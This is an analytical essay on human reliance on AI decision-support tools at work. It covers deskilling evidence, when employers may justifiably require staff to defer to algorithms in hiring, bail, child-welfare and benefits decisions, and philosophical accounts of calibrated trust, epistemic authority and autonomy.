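An experiment by He and colleagues shows that AI can also teach. They trained 336 medical novices at a Chinese hospital to diagnose lung cancer from scans. Some saw AI annotations during a 25-minute workshop, and some had AI help when they later diagnosed 30 new cases. The table gives the average share of correct diagnoses.

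| Workshop | No AI help with new cases | AI help with new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 67.8% | 75.5% |
| With AI | 71.0% | 81.3% |

Novices who had trained with AI did 3.2 percentage points better when working alone. The AI's annotations outlined each nodule and listed its features, so trainees could see what to look for instead of receiving only an answer. In a second experiment, AI help with earlier cases also improved later work done without AI.

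It is less clear that the training made novices better at overriding the AI. Among those who had AI help with the new cases, people trained with AI rejected correct advice less often (15.5 per cent, compared with 22.8 per cent), but both groups rejected wrong advice about two-thirds of the time. A stricter definition of when the AI had diagnosed cancer gave a more favourable result. The novices had only brief training, so the experiment does not show whether years of AI use would help or harm them.

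The effect of AI assistance on skill seems to depend on its form. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which school students with unrestricted AI did better at practice mathematics problems but worse once they lost access to it. A version designed to support learning largely avoided this harm. At work, however, learning may compete with output. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals and found that ways of using AI that preserved understanding tended to interfere with completing the task. A claims reviewer with a tight quota may have to give up the practice she needs to stay competent.

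### What domain-specific autonomy consists of

Losing a skill can affect an employee's autonomy as well as the quality of her work. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, define domain-specific autonomy as the capacity for self-governed action within a particular area of skill or expertise. A radiologist might lose autonomy in reading scans but keep it in the rest of her life. Domain-specific autonomy requires skilled competence, the ability to make informed judgements in the area. It also requires authentic values, meaning that the priorities guiding a person's work are her own, such as a recruiter's view of how to weigh experience against potential.

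Opaque advice can reduce competence immediately if it comes without signals of failure. Radiologists learn to recognise when an MRI scan is going wrong, for instance because the patient is not holding his breath, and they pause it. A wrong AI output, by contrast, often looks just like a right one, so the user cannot tell when to rely on the advice and when to check it more closely. Showing the system's confidence may not help, because it can be very high even when the output is wrong.

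Competence can also decline over time, and Buijsman and colleagues distinguish losing skilled judgement from losing confidence in it. A doctor who still diagnoses well but has lost confidence in her ability may accept an output she should override. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports a survey of 319 knowledge workers that fits this concern. People with more confidence in AI engaged in less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own skills maintained it. The survey cannot show whether the confidence or the difference in critical thinking came first.

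The argument about failure signals is strongest where staff see little besides the output. The loan officer described earlier had a warning that the software did not provide, because the officer knew the system had been trained on too few gig-economy incomes. Staff who can read the whole file and know how the system was built may keep much of their competence even if the system is opaque.

Authentic values can change over a career, but Buijsman and colleagues argue that a person must at least be able to notice the change, because otherwise she cannot judge whether it fits who she is. They cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote about social media with a writing assistant that favoured one side. Participants tended to adopt its slant in their posts and in the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10 per cent noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and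 30 per cent when it did not. In an experiment by Vicente and Matute, people who had classified medical images with a biased AI continued to make more errors after losing access to it.

These experiments show that AI can influence people without their noticing, but they measured opinions and errors after brief use, not professional values after years of work. They also don't show that people are unable to notice the influence, since the participants could presumably have recognised the slant if someone had pointed it out. Colleagues influence values in much the same way. A new nurse may pick up her ward's attitude to pain relief without deciding to, and few people would call that attitude inauthentic for this reason alone. Buijsman and colleagues could reply that she can ask her coworkers for their reasons, whereas she may get none from an opaque system.

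### How staff experience their discretion

Many staff like advisory tools. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports a survey of 124 doctors in the US veterans' health system with access to AI for colonoscopy. Nearly 78 per cent liked using it, half thought it gave too many false alarms, and a quarter worried about relying on it too much. They had some reason to like it: detection rates rose by 4.2 percentage points at the 42 facilities that received it and fell slightly at 97 others. The reported answers do not show whether the doctors also felt free to disagree with the tool.

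In a 2023 study by Wessel, cited by Buijsman and colleagues, financial professionals said that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to do the work without it. Such accounts may understate the problem, since *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) notes that professionals may be unaware of their own skill decay and often play it down.

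Advisory tools can also change what it is like to exercise discretion. *When AI Becomes Extra Work* (2026) describes clinicians who must check the data behind an alert and record whether they agree, even when they have already reached a clear assessment. They can still disagree, but they must now document a judgement they used to make privately.

Workers have a different complaint about systems that monitor or direct their work. At Kaiser, timed calls and scripts limited what nurses could do for a patient, regardless of what they thought the patient needed. Some former naviHealth employees valued nH Predict as information but objected to its use as a target. Surveying staff only on whether they like "the AI" would miss this difference.

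### Does less discretion mean less autonomy?

Discretion is the extent to which an employer lets an employee use her own judgement. She can have a lot of it and still lack autonomy in Buijsman and colleagues' sense. For example, a reviewer may be free to override any AI output but no longer know when she should.

A worker can also lose discretion without losing much autonomy. A newly qualified nurse may welcome a rule requiring her to act on every sepsis alert, because she understands the reason for it and wants to protect her patients. Buijsman and colleagues accept that some losses are harmless. A programmer who can no longer code well alone may have given up little if she produces better software with an AI assistant. They worry more about people losing the ability to make decisions or control their own values.

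AI advice can even expand what a novice can do. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* describes a study of 5,000 customer service agents in which AI assistance raised the productivity of novice and low-skilled workers by 34 per cent but did little for the most experienced. If a new agent can solve problems she would otherwise have passed to a senior colleague, her employer can give her more responsibility. That gain may last only as long as she has the tool, and Brookings says such results do not settle the worry about how novices develop.

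An employee's approval of the guidance is some evidence that it respects her autonomy, but that evidence is weaker if the tool has worn down her confidence. Someone who doubts her judgement because she has not used it for years may welcome guidance more than she did at the start. A satisfaction survey cannot show whether she still has the skill, but asking her to decide some cases without the system would.

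Penalties affect autonomy differently from opaque advice. Physicians who fear losing their licences if they prescribe against NarxCare may keep their skill and their values but be unable to act on them safely. Buijsman and colleagues attribute this harm to the arrangements around the system, not to the physician's interaction with it. NarxCare is evidence about pressure, and the skill studies above concern AI use without a duty to follow the advice, so neither shows whether a mandate to follow it would speed up deskilling. It might if staff stop reading the files, but a claims reviewer who still reads them and knows when a denial she signs is wrong is still practising the skill.

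## When is an employer right to require deference?

An employer may be right to require employees to follow an AI system if clients get better decisions, even though this can reduce employees' discretion and perhaps their skill. When a caseworker overrides a correct output and refuses a valid claim, the claimant does not benefit from her freedom to disagree.

### Consistency and the comparison with protocols

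Discretion can be unfair to clients even when it does not make decisions less accurate. Suppose two people submit the same claim with the same evidence. One caseworker follows the system and pays, while another distrusts it and refuses. The second claimant can reasonably object that the result depended on who opened the file. Overrides can also differ by race. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites earlier work by Albright showing that Kentucky judges overrode the low and moderate risk ratings of black defendants more often than those of white defendants.

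A mandate would remove these differences, but it would also apply the system's mistakes to everyone. If the software underrates people with irregular incomes, a mandate would prevent loan officers from correcting for it, as some would if they had discretion.

Employers already make skilled staff follow procedures they may disagree with. A hospital may require a surgical team to complete a checklist even when everyone is sure nothing is missing, because the hospital cannot tell in advance which confident team is wrong. Departures from medical guidelines are often poor decisions. Angelova and colleagues cite research by Abaluck and others on patients with an irregular heartbeat, in which most departures had no measurable justification and many doctors did no better than chance. But they also cite Finkelstein and others, who found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines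 less often than other patients do, perhaps because doctors know when a guideline does not fit.

The comparison with checklists is limited because a mandate to follow an AI system dictates what staff conclude, whereas a checklist usually sets out what they should check. Staff can also read a written protocol to see which patients it covers, but an AI output may not show that a case is unusual.

### When overrides improve accuracy

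In a yes/no task, an override is right exactly when the output was wrong. Each right override therefore adds one correct decision and each wrong one removes one. If staff make n overrides and a share c of them are right, the number of correct decisions changes by

n × c − n × (1 − c) = n × (2c − 1)

If both kinds of error are equally serious, overrides help only if more than half are right. In the example of 100 claims, the caseworker overrode the system nine times, correcting three errors and introducing six. Requiring her to defer every time would therefore raise the number of correct decisions from 77 to 80.

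The rule is different when there are more than two possible answers, because an override may replace one wrong answer with another. Suppose a doctor overrides ten of the system's diagnoses. She corrects four mistakes, changes three right diagnoses to wrong ones, and replaces three wrong diagnoses with other wrong ones. Only 40 per cent of her overrides are right, but she still gets one more diagnosis right than if she had followed the system.

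Overrides are less likely to help as the system improves. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of a person who receives advice from a system, assuming that the person's errors and the system's are independent. Suppose a reviewer working alone is right on 70 per cent of yes/no claims and the system is right on 99 per cent. In 1,000 claims, she will start out wrong on 297 that the system gets right, and she will be right on only seven that the system gets wrong. If she keeps all seven right answers but also keeps 3 per cent of the 297 wrong ones, she will make more errors than if she had always deferred.

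### When one error is worse than the other

The result can reverse if one kind of error does more harm than the other. Suppose that in all nine of the caseworker's overrides, the system recommended refusing the claim and she paid it. Her three correct overrides prevented wrong refusals, and her six wrong ones caused wrong payments. The table sets the harm of a wrong payment at 1.

| Harm of a wrong refusal | Harm prevented by 3 right overrides | Harm caused by 6 wrong overrides | Net benefit of overrides |
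|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 15 | 6 | 9 |

In the last row, a mandate would still produce three more correct decisions, but it would leave claimants and the public worse off overall. Overriding a refusal is worthwhile there if the chance of being right is above 1/(1 + 5), or about 17 per cent, while overriding a recommendation to pay would require more than 83 per cent. The formula is the same as for the reviewer's override threshold, with harm to other people in place of the blame she would face.

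A benefits agency that considers wrongly refusing a claim much worse than wrongly paying one could require deference only when the system recommends payment. Caseworkers would need approval to refuse a claim that the system recommends paying, but would not need approval to pay one that it recommends refusing.

### Managers who overrode a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that were filling low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test, and an algorithm rated applicants green, yellow or red based on their answers. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they preferred. Turnover was a serious problem because the firms spent weeks training new workers, and half of those who left did so within 99 days. Workers hired after a site introduced the test stayed about 25 per cent longer.

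The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. On average, managers made about 22 per cent of the exceptions they could have made, but some made many more than others. Managers with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who left about 6 per cent sooner, even when the researchers compared managers at the same site with similar applicants.

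Hoffman and colleagues also looked at higher-rated applicants whom managers had passed over but hired in a later month. Green applicants stayed 14 per cent longer than the red applicants chosen ahead of them, and yellow applicants stayed 12 per cent longer. If managers had made exceptions because they knew something useful about the red applicants, the red applicants should have stayed longer. Among the quarter of hires with productivity records, the researchers found no sign that exceptions led to higher output, so managers do not appear to have been choosing people who worked faster but left sooner.

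The evidence supports making fewer exceptions, but it does not show that firms should allow none. None of the firms required managers to hire strictly by the test, so the researchers could not observe how such a rule would work. They also saw only who was hired, so in some apparent exceptions every green applicant may have turned the job down. They mention a cap on exceptions as a possible compromise, and warn that strict limits could demoralise managers and waste the knowledge of those who choose well. The managers in the study generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. A manager who hires for her own team might do better.

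### Judges who overrode a risk score

Overrides in bail decisions are harder to judge, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed court or committed a crime if released. Angelova and colleagues addressed this with 37,855 cases from a large American city, which assigned defendants to 62 judges more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so their cases showed roughly how often such defendants miss court or commit crimes. The researchers used this to estimate how much misconduct would have occurred if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because otherwise a strict judge could look more accurate by jailing more people.

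The judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain. The misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. The algorithm simply added up points for factors such as age and previous arrests. The city used this version from 2016 to early 2020.

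About a tenth of the judges beat the algorithm. In a survey, these judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Letting the good judges override the algorithm and requiring the others to follow it seems sensible but would be hard to do, because the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to tell which ones were good, even with an average of about 600 cases each. An employer with a few dozen overrides per employee would find it even harder to identify the good ones.

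The results may not apply to jobs where staff know their clients better. These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and hearings generally lasted less than five minutes. The law also allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct, whereas a caseworker or nurse often has several legitimate aims.

Greater pressure to follow a good algorithm does not always improve results. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so the additional detentions apparently prevented little misconduct, perhaps because the overrides the judges gave up were not the harmful ones.

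### Experiments that compare people, AI and both together

If everyone obeyed a mandate to defer, the results would be the same as the AI system's alone. Experiments that compare the performance of people, AI and the two together can therefore indicate whether a mandate would help. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the results.

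People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. Adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 when the AI was better alone, while adding AI raised performance by 0.46 when people were better alone.

Two tasks from one set of experiments show that requiring deference can raise or lower accuracy. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying birds, the figures were 81, 73 and 90 per cent. A mandate to follow the AI would have raised accuracy from 69 to 73 per cent in the first task and lowered it from 90 to 73 per cent in the second. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when to trust the AI.

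This is useful evidence for an employer whose system clearly outperforms its staff, since the person made the final decision in over 95 per cent of the human-AI systems. However, results varied greatly between experiments, and many participants were students or online workers. The researchers could also see afterwards whether the person or the AI had done better, whereas an employer has to find out before imposing a mandate. The average shortfall may also have shrunk over time, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

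*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with higher-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with deliberately imperfect AI. This result could support requiring staff to follow the better system, since the recruiters using it were adding less to it, but it could equally support keeping staff alert by other means.

### What studies from 2026 add

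Some recent studies contradict the pattern in the meta-analysis. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns cases in which a court may rule against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. People alone did worse than the AI assistant on every legal requirement they checked, but people working with the assistant generally did better than either, an advantage they would have lost if they had been required to defer to it. They accepted some of its mistakes but caught most of them, and gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from its wrong ones.

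*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found a similar benefit in answering questions. People alone were right slightly more than a third of the time, and an AI system chosen at random was right a little over half the time. Working with two AI systems, people were right 81.7 per cent of the time. Even someone who knew which AI was better for each question would have reached only about 75 per cent by following it. Only 7.7 per cent of final answers differed from both AI responses, so much of people's contribution probably came from choosing between the two. A mandate to follow a single system would prevent that choice.

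There is some reason to doubt that an employer could make staff follow the system when it is confident and rely on their judgement when it is not. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports results for 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, where participants saw its two candidate answers. They adopted the model's suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong. Seeing the answers helped on questions the model got right but not meaningfully on those it got wrong, where an employer would most need human judgement.

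These findings do not show whether stronger models generally make mandates better or worse. The legal reviewers could check specific requirements against documents, which probably made errors easier to spot. In tasks without such evidence, staff may be able to do little more than guess at when the system is wrong.

### Staff who caught mistaken scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied the child-welfare risk score that Allegheny County introduced in August 2016. A technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some of the score's inputs, so staff who took reports of abuse sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made up to December 2017.

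Staff used their own judgement as well as the score on the screen. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 out of 20 but should have been higher, they sent almost 60 per cent of cases for investigation, compared with about 30 per cent of other cases with the same displayed scores. The investigations usually supported their judgement. More than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated families.

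Staff used their judgement even when the score was so high that they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. They investigated 66 per cent of all the cases the software flagged this way, but only 57 per cent of those it flagged by mistake. A mandate without exceptions would have sent investigators to all the wrongly flagged families, including the 43 per cent that staff chose not to investigate.

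The study was retrospective, and many of the errors in the scores were small. A recalculated score is still a prediction, so it cannot prove that any particular override was right. Staff were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. They also had advantages that other employees may lack. They heard the original call, could open the underlying records and had learned to make these decisions before the software arrived. Someone who has never made these decisions without the score might not do as well.

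### Information and aims that the system leaves out

Staff may have relevant information that the system lacks. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) examined 5,269 meetings between students and five advisers at Georgia State University, where software flagged students at academic risk. They estimated that advisers plausibly used information the software lacked when choosing two out of three of their interventions. Notes from the meetings mentioned money problems, personal circumstances and career goals. The statistical test can identify some interventions that show no expertise, but passing it does not prove that an adviser chose well. The software also didn't tell advisers what to do about the students it flagged, so the study does not measure the quality of overrides.

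The strongest field evidence against a mandate comes from another child-protection agency. In a trial of 4,681 reports, described in *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly gave teams of social workers access to a risk score for some families, which the workers could ignore. Children in the group with access had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the workers did not investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores. They seem to have used the score to direct their attention to other information, such as recent changes in a family.

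Grimon and Mills then estimated what would have happened if the agency had let the algorithm decide alone, or had required an investigation above a certain score. Workers with discretion probably did better than they would have under either rule. This evidence is weaker than the trial, because no families were subject to those rules. But even an accurate prediction may be a poor basis for a mandate, because the score estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care, while the workers had to decide whether an investigation would help. A child can be at high risk but already have every service the agency could offer.

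A system may also be designed to serve the employer more than the client. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, gives the example of credit software that a bank designs to avoid risky loans, even if it also rejects some people who would repay. A high success rate among approved loans would justify following the software for the bank's purposes, but would not show that applicants were getting fair decisions, because the software could still be refusing many good applicants.

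### Changed conditions and the detection of failures

A requirement to defer to a system may stop being justified as conditions change. The city that Angelova and colleagues studied developed its bail tool using data on local defendants and updated it several times as the population changed. It stopped using the tool in early 2020, when the pandemic ended in-person interviews. If a mandate to follow the tool had stayed in force, judges would have had to follow scores based on less reliable information.

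Overrides can reveal such a change. If staff normally override 3 per cent of outputs and the figure rises to 12 per cent in one office, managers have a reason to investigate. A strict mandate to defer removes this signal. But overrides work as a warning only if someone examines them. In Allegheny County, staff corrected for many of the wrong scores but apparently did not identify the fault that produced them.

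An employer could preserve some of this information by asking staff to record their disagreement even when they must follow the output. Independent reviewers could then check a sample of those cases. This would work less well if employees stopped reading files because their opinion no longer affected the result, or if they feared that managers would hold their disagreements against them.

### Conditions for a justified mandate

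Before requiring deference, an employer should compare the system with staff who are using it, on its own recent cases. In the example of 100 claims, this means comparing the system's 80 correct decisions with the 77 the caseworker gets right when using it. Using the caseworker's unaided score of 70 would exaggerate the benefit of a mandate. The employer should also judge decisions by whether clients get what they are entitled to, and give more weight to more harmful errors.

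This local validation needs enough cases. If three of nine overrides are right, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share of correct overrides runs from about 7 to 70 per cent, so the employer cannot tell whether most overrides are harmful. If 30 of 90 are right, the interval is roughly 24 to 43 per cent, and the case for restricting overrides is much stronger. The employer should also check results for different groups of clients, since a system that does well on average may do badly for the people whose cases staff most often override.

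Even then, a blanket mandate is seldom the best policy, because some wrong outputs are easy to recognise. The employer could let staff override the software when they can point to specific evidence, such as a missing document or an income that the software misread. If this exception had allowed two of the caseworker's three correct overrides and only one of her six wrong ones, she would have made 81 correct decisions, one more than under a blanket mandate. Staff must be able to use the exception quickly and without risking a poor appraisal, or they will in practice be under a blanket mandate.

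A second opinion could do a little better. *Beyond AI advice* analyses an arrangement in which a person and an AI system judge each case independently and a second person settles any disagreement. If a second caseworker were right on 70 per cent of the 34 disagreements in the example, the office would get about 82 claims right. But the disputed claims may be harder than average, and the office would have to pay someone to read 34 files again.

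Finally, the employer should limit the mandate to the kinds of case it has tested and suspend it when the software, the available information or the clients change. A hospital that required nurses to order a blood test after every sepsis alert could meet these conditions fairly easily. An unnecessary test does little harm compared with a missed infection, a doctor still decides on the treatment, and nurses could still order a test without an alert.

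NaviHealth's target for nursing-home stays is much harder to defend on the public evidence, because the company had published no test of its predictions and the predictions did not measure how long a patient needed care.

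## What separates tolerable from objectionable reliance?

An employee who is free to disagree with an AI system still has to decide how far to rely on it. Philosophers and automation researchers have proposed five criteria for judging that choice: calibration, authority, responsiveness, the duty to exercise judgement, and autonomy. Each explains why some reliance seems acceptable, but each also leads to odd or uncertain conclusions in some cases.

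### Calibration

Reliance is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability. Jovchevski and colleagues take reliability to mean the system's actual competence, including its limits in the situation at hand. People use outputs to get decisions right, so relying on them more or less than the system's performance warrants leads to avoidable errors.

The criterion works well when reliability differs between recognisable groups. Suppose a loan score correctly classifies 850 of 900 salaried applicants and 50 of 100 applicants with gig-economy incomes, which makes it right 90 per cent of the time overall. A loan officer who treats every score as 90 per cent reliable trusts it far too much for gig workers, for whom it does no better than a coin toss.

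But every applicant belongs to many groups. A gig worker may also be a homeowner and a long-standing customer, and the score may be unreliable for gig workers but very reliable for long-standing customers. The bank could look only at people who are all three, but it may have just six of them on record. It is often unclear which group's reliability rate should count.

The user may also have no way of knowing the rate. In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, the philosopher Dina Babushkina imagines someone deciding whether to adopt an animal she cannot see. An image classifier gives the probability that it is a dog rather than a wolf. The classifier has a high success rate, but every wolf in its training images stood in snow, so it identifies wolves by the snow. If the animal is a wolf photographed on grass, the adopter's trust can match the reported success rate and still be dangerously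 high. She over-relies if the standard is the classifier's actual reliability for such a photograph, but not if it is what she could expect beforehand, as Fok proposes.

### Authority

People often follow a doctor or pharmacist without working through the evidence themselves. The most influential theory of when one person may rightly direct another comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), describes his subject as the possible justification of subjecting one's will to that of another. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions in Raz's answer:

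- The person would act better on the reasons she already has by following the directives than by deciding for herself. This is the *normal justification thesis*.
- Acting on the right reasons matters more in this case than deciding for oneself. Choosing a spouse would probably fail this condition.
- The directives rest on an attempt to weigh the reasons that already apply to the person who must follow them.

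Raz also holds that an authoritative directive replaces the person's own reasons for acting differently. Suppose a senior doctor tells a nurse to withhold a drug that the nurse thinks would help. On Raz's view, the nurse should not weigh the instruction against her own view of the drug. The doctor has already considered the patient's need, so the nurse would be counting it twice.

Another argument, which *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) calls the track-record argument, is about accuracy. If a source is reliably more accurate than someone, mixing its verdicts with her own risks bringing back some of her errors. In the worked example, the caseworker got 77 claims right by mixing the two, while the system alone got 80 right.

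The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extends Raz's account from action to belief. According to the review of *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks a person should adopt an authority's belief if she conscientiously judges that doing so is more likely to give her a belief that survives her own reflection than working it out herself. The authority's belief then replaces the person's other reasons, and if the authority had believed the opposite, she would have had reason to believe that instead. Zagzebski thinks even thermometers and GPS systems are authorities in this sense. A nurse who thinks a patient feels feverish but reads 36.8 degrees on a working thermometer normally accepts the reading rather than averaging it with her own estimate.

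Jennifer Lackey and other philosophers hold that an expert's word is evidence, perhaps very strong evidence, to be weighed with everything else one knows. Lange reports Lackey's objection that replacing one's own reasons with an authority's word can entrench people in corrupt communities, because they struggle to reassess misguided authorities they have learned to trust. Christoph Jäger, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), calls Zagzebski's view "Hobbesian" and argues that it has problematic results. Lange applies one worry to AI, that a doctor who drops her clinical reasons in favor of an unexplained diagnosis is left with a conclusion she does not understand. Dormandy argues in *Three Types of Belief on Authority* that in some common situations, replacing one's reasons is not the best route to the truth.

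A dosing tool might, for example, recommend ten times the usual dose for a child. If the tool's output replaced all of a nurse's own reasons, she would have to ignore her knowledge that the dose is dangerous. A defender of replacement can answer that such a dose is a sign that the tool has broken down, so it is not an authority in this case. That is a good answer, but it means the nurse must keep using her own knowledge to recognise a breakdown.

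Lange proposes a rule that does this. A user should withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise she should defer. Lange presents this as a way of weighing all the evidence, but outside the four situations the user follows the output without weighing anything. In practice the rule is close to a cautious version of Zagzebski's view. Under both, a recruiter should ignore a vague hunch based on facts that the system also had, whereas someone who treats outputs purely as evidence would give the hunch some weight. Hoffman and colleagues' study gives a reason to doubt such hunches, because the hiring managers' exceptions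 led to shorter stays.

### Can an AI output be an authority?

An AI output does not fit Raz's idea of authority over action very well. A risk score is a prediction and does not tell anyone what to do, and it may not reflect all the reasons that apply to the employee, such as a client's legal rights. Any duty a caseworker has to follow a score comes from her employer's instruction. An AI system is more like the "technical devices" Raz discusses than like a commander. He compares using such devices to following an authority, since in both cases a person's own judgement leads her to rely on something else.

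The employer's instruction might meet Raz's conditions if staff treat clients better by following it. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that better results are the wrong kind of reason for authority. An accountant may manage a client's money better than the client would, but that does not give the accountant a right to command the client. If Darwall is correct, an employer's right to instruct staff has to come from something other than the accuracy of its software, such as the employment relationship.

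An output is a better candidate for authority over belief. McMyler, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemption, and Normative Power*, notes that Zagzebski's first cases concern trusting another person's way of forming a belief over one's own, rather than trusting what an expert says. An AI system may have no beliefs in the ordinary sense, but Lange argues that a superior and reliable position for answering a question is enough for such authority. He still thinks few current systems qualify, because they would need sustained accuracy, continuing checks and some way for users to notice when they should not defer. Specialised medical-imaging systems come close after rigorous clinical validation.

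An employer cannot justify trust in a system by pointing out that staff accept 95 per cent of its outputs, because frequent agreement does not show that the system deserves authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar distinction in politics between a state that people generally obey and one with a right to rule.

A system could also be accurate without staff having any evidence that it is. Raz says that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, though Kirby finds that other parts of Raz's work suggest otherwise. Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* criticises Raz's account because of this condition. Staff could meet the condition without understanding how an opaque system works, by relying on a good local test. NaviHealth's coordinators had no published test of nH Predict. Even if its predictions were excellent,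 a coordinator who deferred to them without such evidence would have been right partly by luck.

### Responsiveness

Suppose a recruiter follows a system because she likes its layout, and the system is right 90 per cent of the time. Her reliance might be perfectly calibrated, but she would rely on the system just as much if its accuracy fell to 60 per cent. A responsive person would notice good evidence against an output, or against the system as a whole, and change what she does. Responsiveness depends on what an employee would do if things went wrong, so it can distinguish two employees with identical records.

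The criterion is meant to prevent errors like those involving the Patriot missile system in the 2003 Iraq War. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research linking automation bias to incidents in which the system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Investigators found that the operators had followed the system's classification even though they had seen that it was unreliable and that some displays were wrong. How much blame they deserve depends on whether they had time to do anything else.

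Information about a system's faults can increase unwarranted trust in it. In an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, also cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, participants learned that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had, but they trusted it more after being told why it might err. The explanation may have made the errors seem exceptional, but it gave participants no reason to think the aid was better than they were.

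People can also be too responsive to contrary evidence. A manager who overrides a hiring test every time an applicant makes a good impression is responding to contrary evidence, but that evidence may be worthless. Sometimes people can reasonably not look for contrary evidence at all. If a sepsis alert calls only for a cheap and safe blood test, a nurse who first spends ten minutes looking for reasons to ignore the alert may do more harm than one who orders the test immediately.

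### The duty to exercise judgement

Some roles seem to require a person to judge the case herself. Babushkina argues that anyone who makes a moral decision with AI is obliged to evaluate her reasons, including her reasons for believing the output. Using AI does not normally excuse her, because she is still free and can look for relevant information.

Jovchevski and colleagues defend a narrower duty for high-stakes decisions. They use it to explain what is wrong with strong automation bias, in which a person attends to evidence against an output but follows it anyway. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

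1. Decisions that may gravely affect someone's life or well-being should involve human moral judgement, out of respect for that person's dignity.
2. The person who decides must therefore be able to justify the decision with reasons about this particular case.
3. Someone who follows an output despite contrary evidence puts a different reason in their place, that the system is generally reliable.
4. That reason is not enough by itself in a high-stakes case.
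5. She therefore fails in her duty, although a human formally made the decision.

The idea behind the first premise comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where critics argue that leaving killing to machines disregards the humanity of the people killed. It is less clear that the idea extends to ordinary work. Someone refused disability benefits may lose her home, while someone refused a higher credit-card limit usually will not.

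The fourth premise is the most disputable. A patient may care most about getting the right diagnosis, and a system's track record is directly relevant to that. Doctors already justify treatments by how well those treatments worked for other people in trials. Jovchevski and colleagues would accept a decision to follow the output if the person has critically reflected on it and made it her own, which they call "deliberative ownership".

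A radiologist might say that she saw the nodule's irregular edge, but that the system has proved more accurate than radiologists on nodules with such edges. Her reason is still based on reliability, but unlike "the system is usually right", it also addresses the contrary evidence. The fourth premise is therefore plausible when the system's record is too general to bear on the case, but much less plausible when the record covers cases just like it.

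The duty fits a benefits hearing well. If a claimant produces a letter from her doctor, the official should be able to say why the letter did or did not change the decision. The duty fits a routine insulin calculation less well, because the patient mainly needs the right dose, and a nurse who reconsiders every calculation may add only delay and mistakes.

Jovchevski and colleagues go further and argue that an error caused by this kind of deference seems morally worse than the same error made by a fully autonomous system with explicit authority to decide. The patient suffers the same harm in both cases, so the claim is hard to accept in general. It is more plausible if the organisation told patients that a person would decide, because deference then also deprives them of the review they were promised.

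### Autonomy

A person acts autonomously when she acts on beliefs and values that are in some sense her own. The philosopher Robert Wolff argued that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, compares this claim with Raz's account, in which people can use their own judgement to decide whom to follow. Zagzebski goes further, arguing that conscientious self-governance requires believing on authority.

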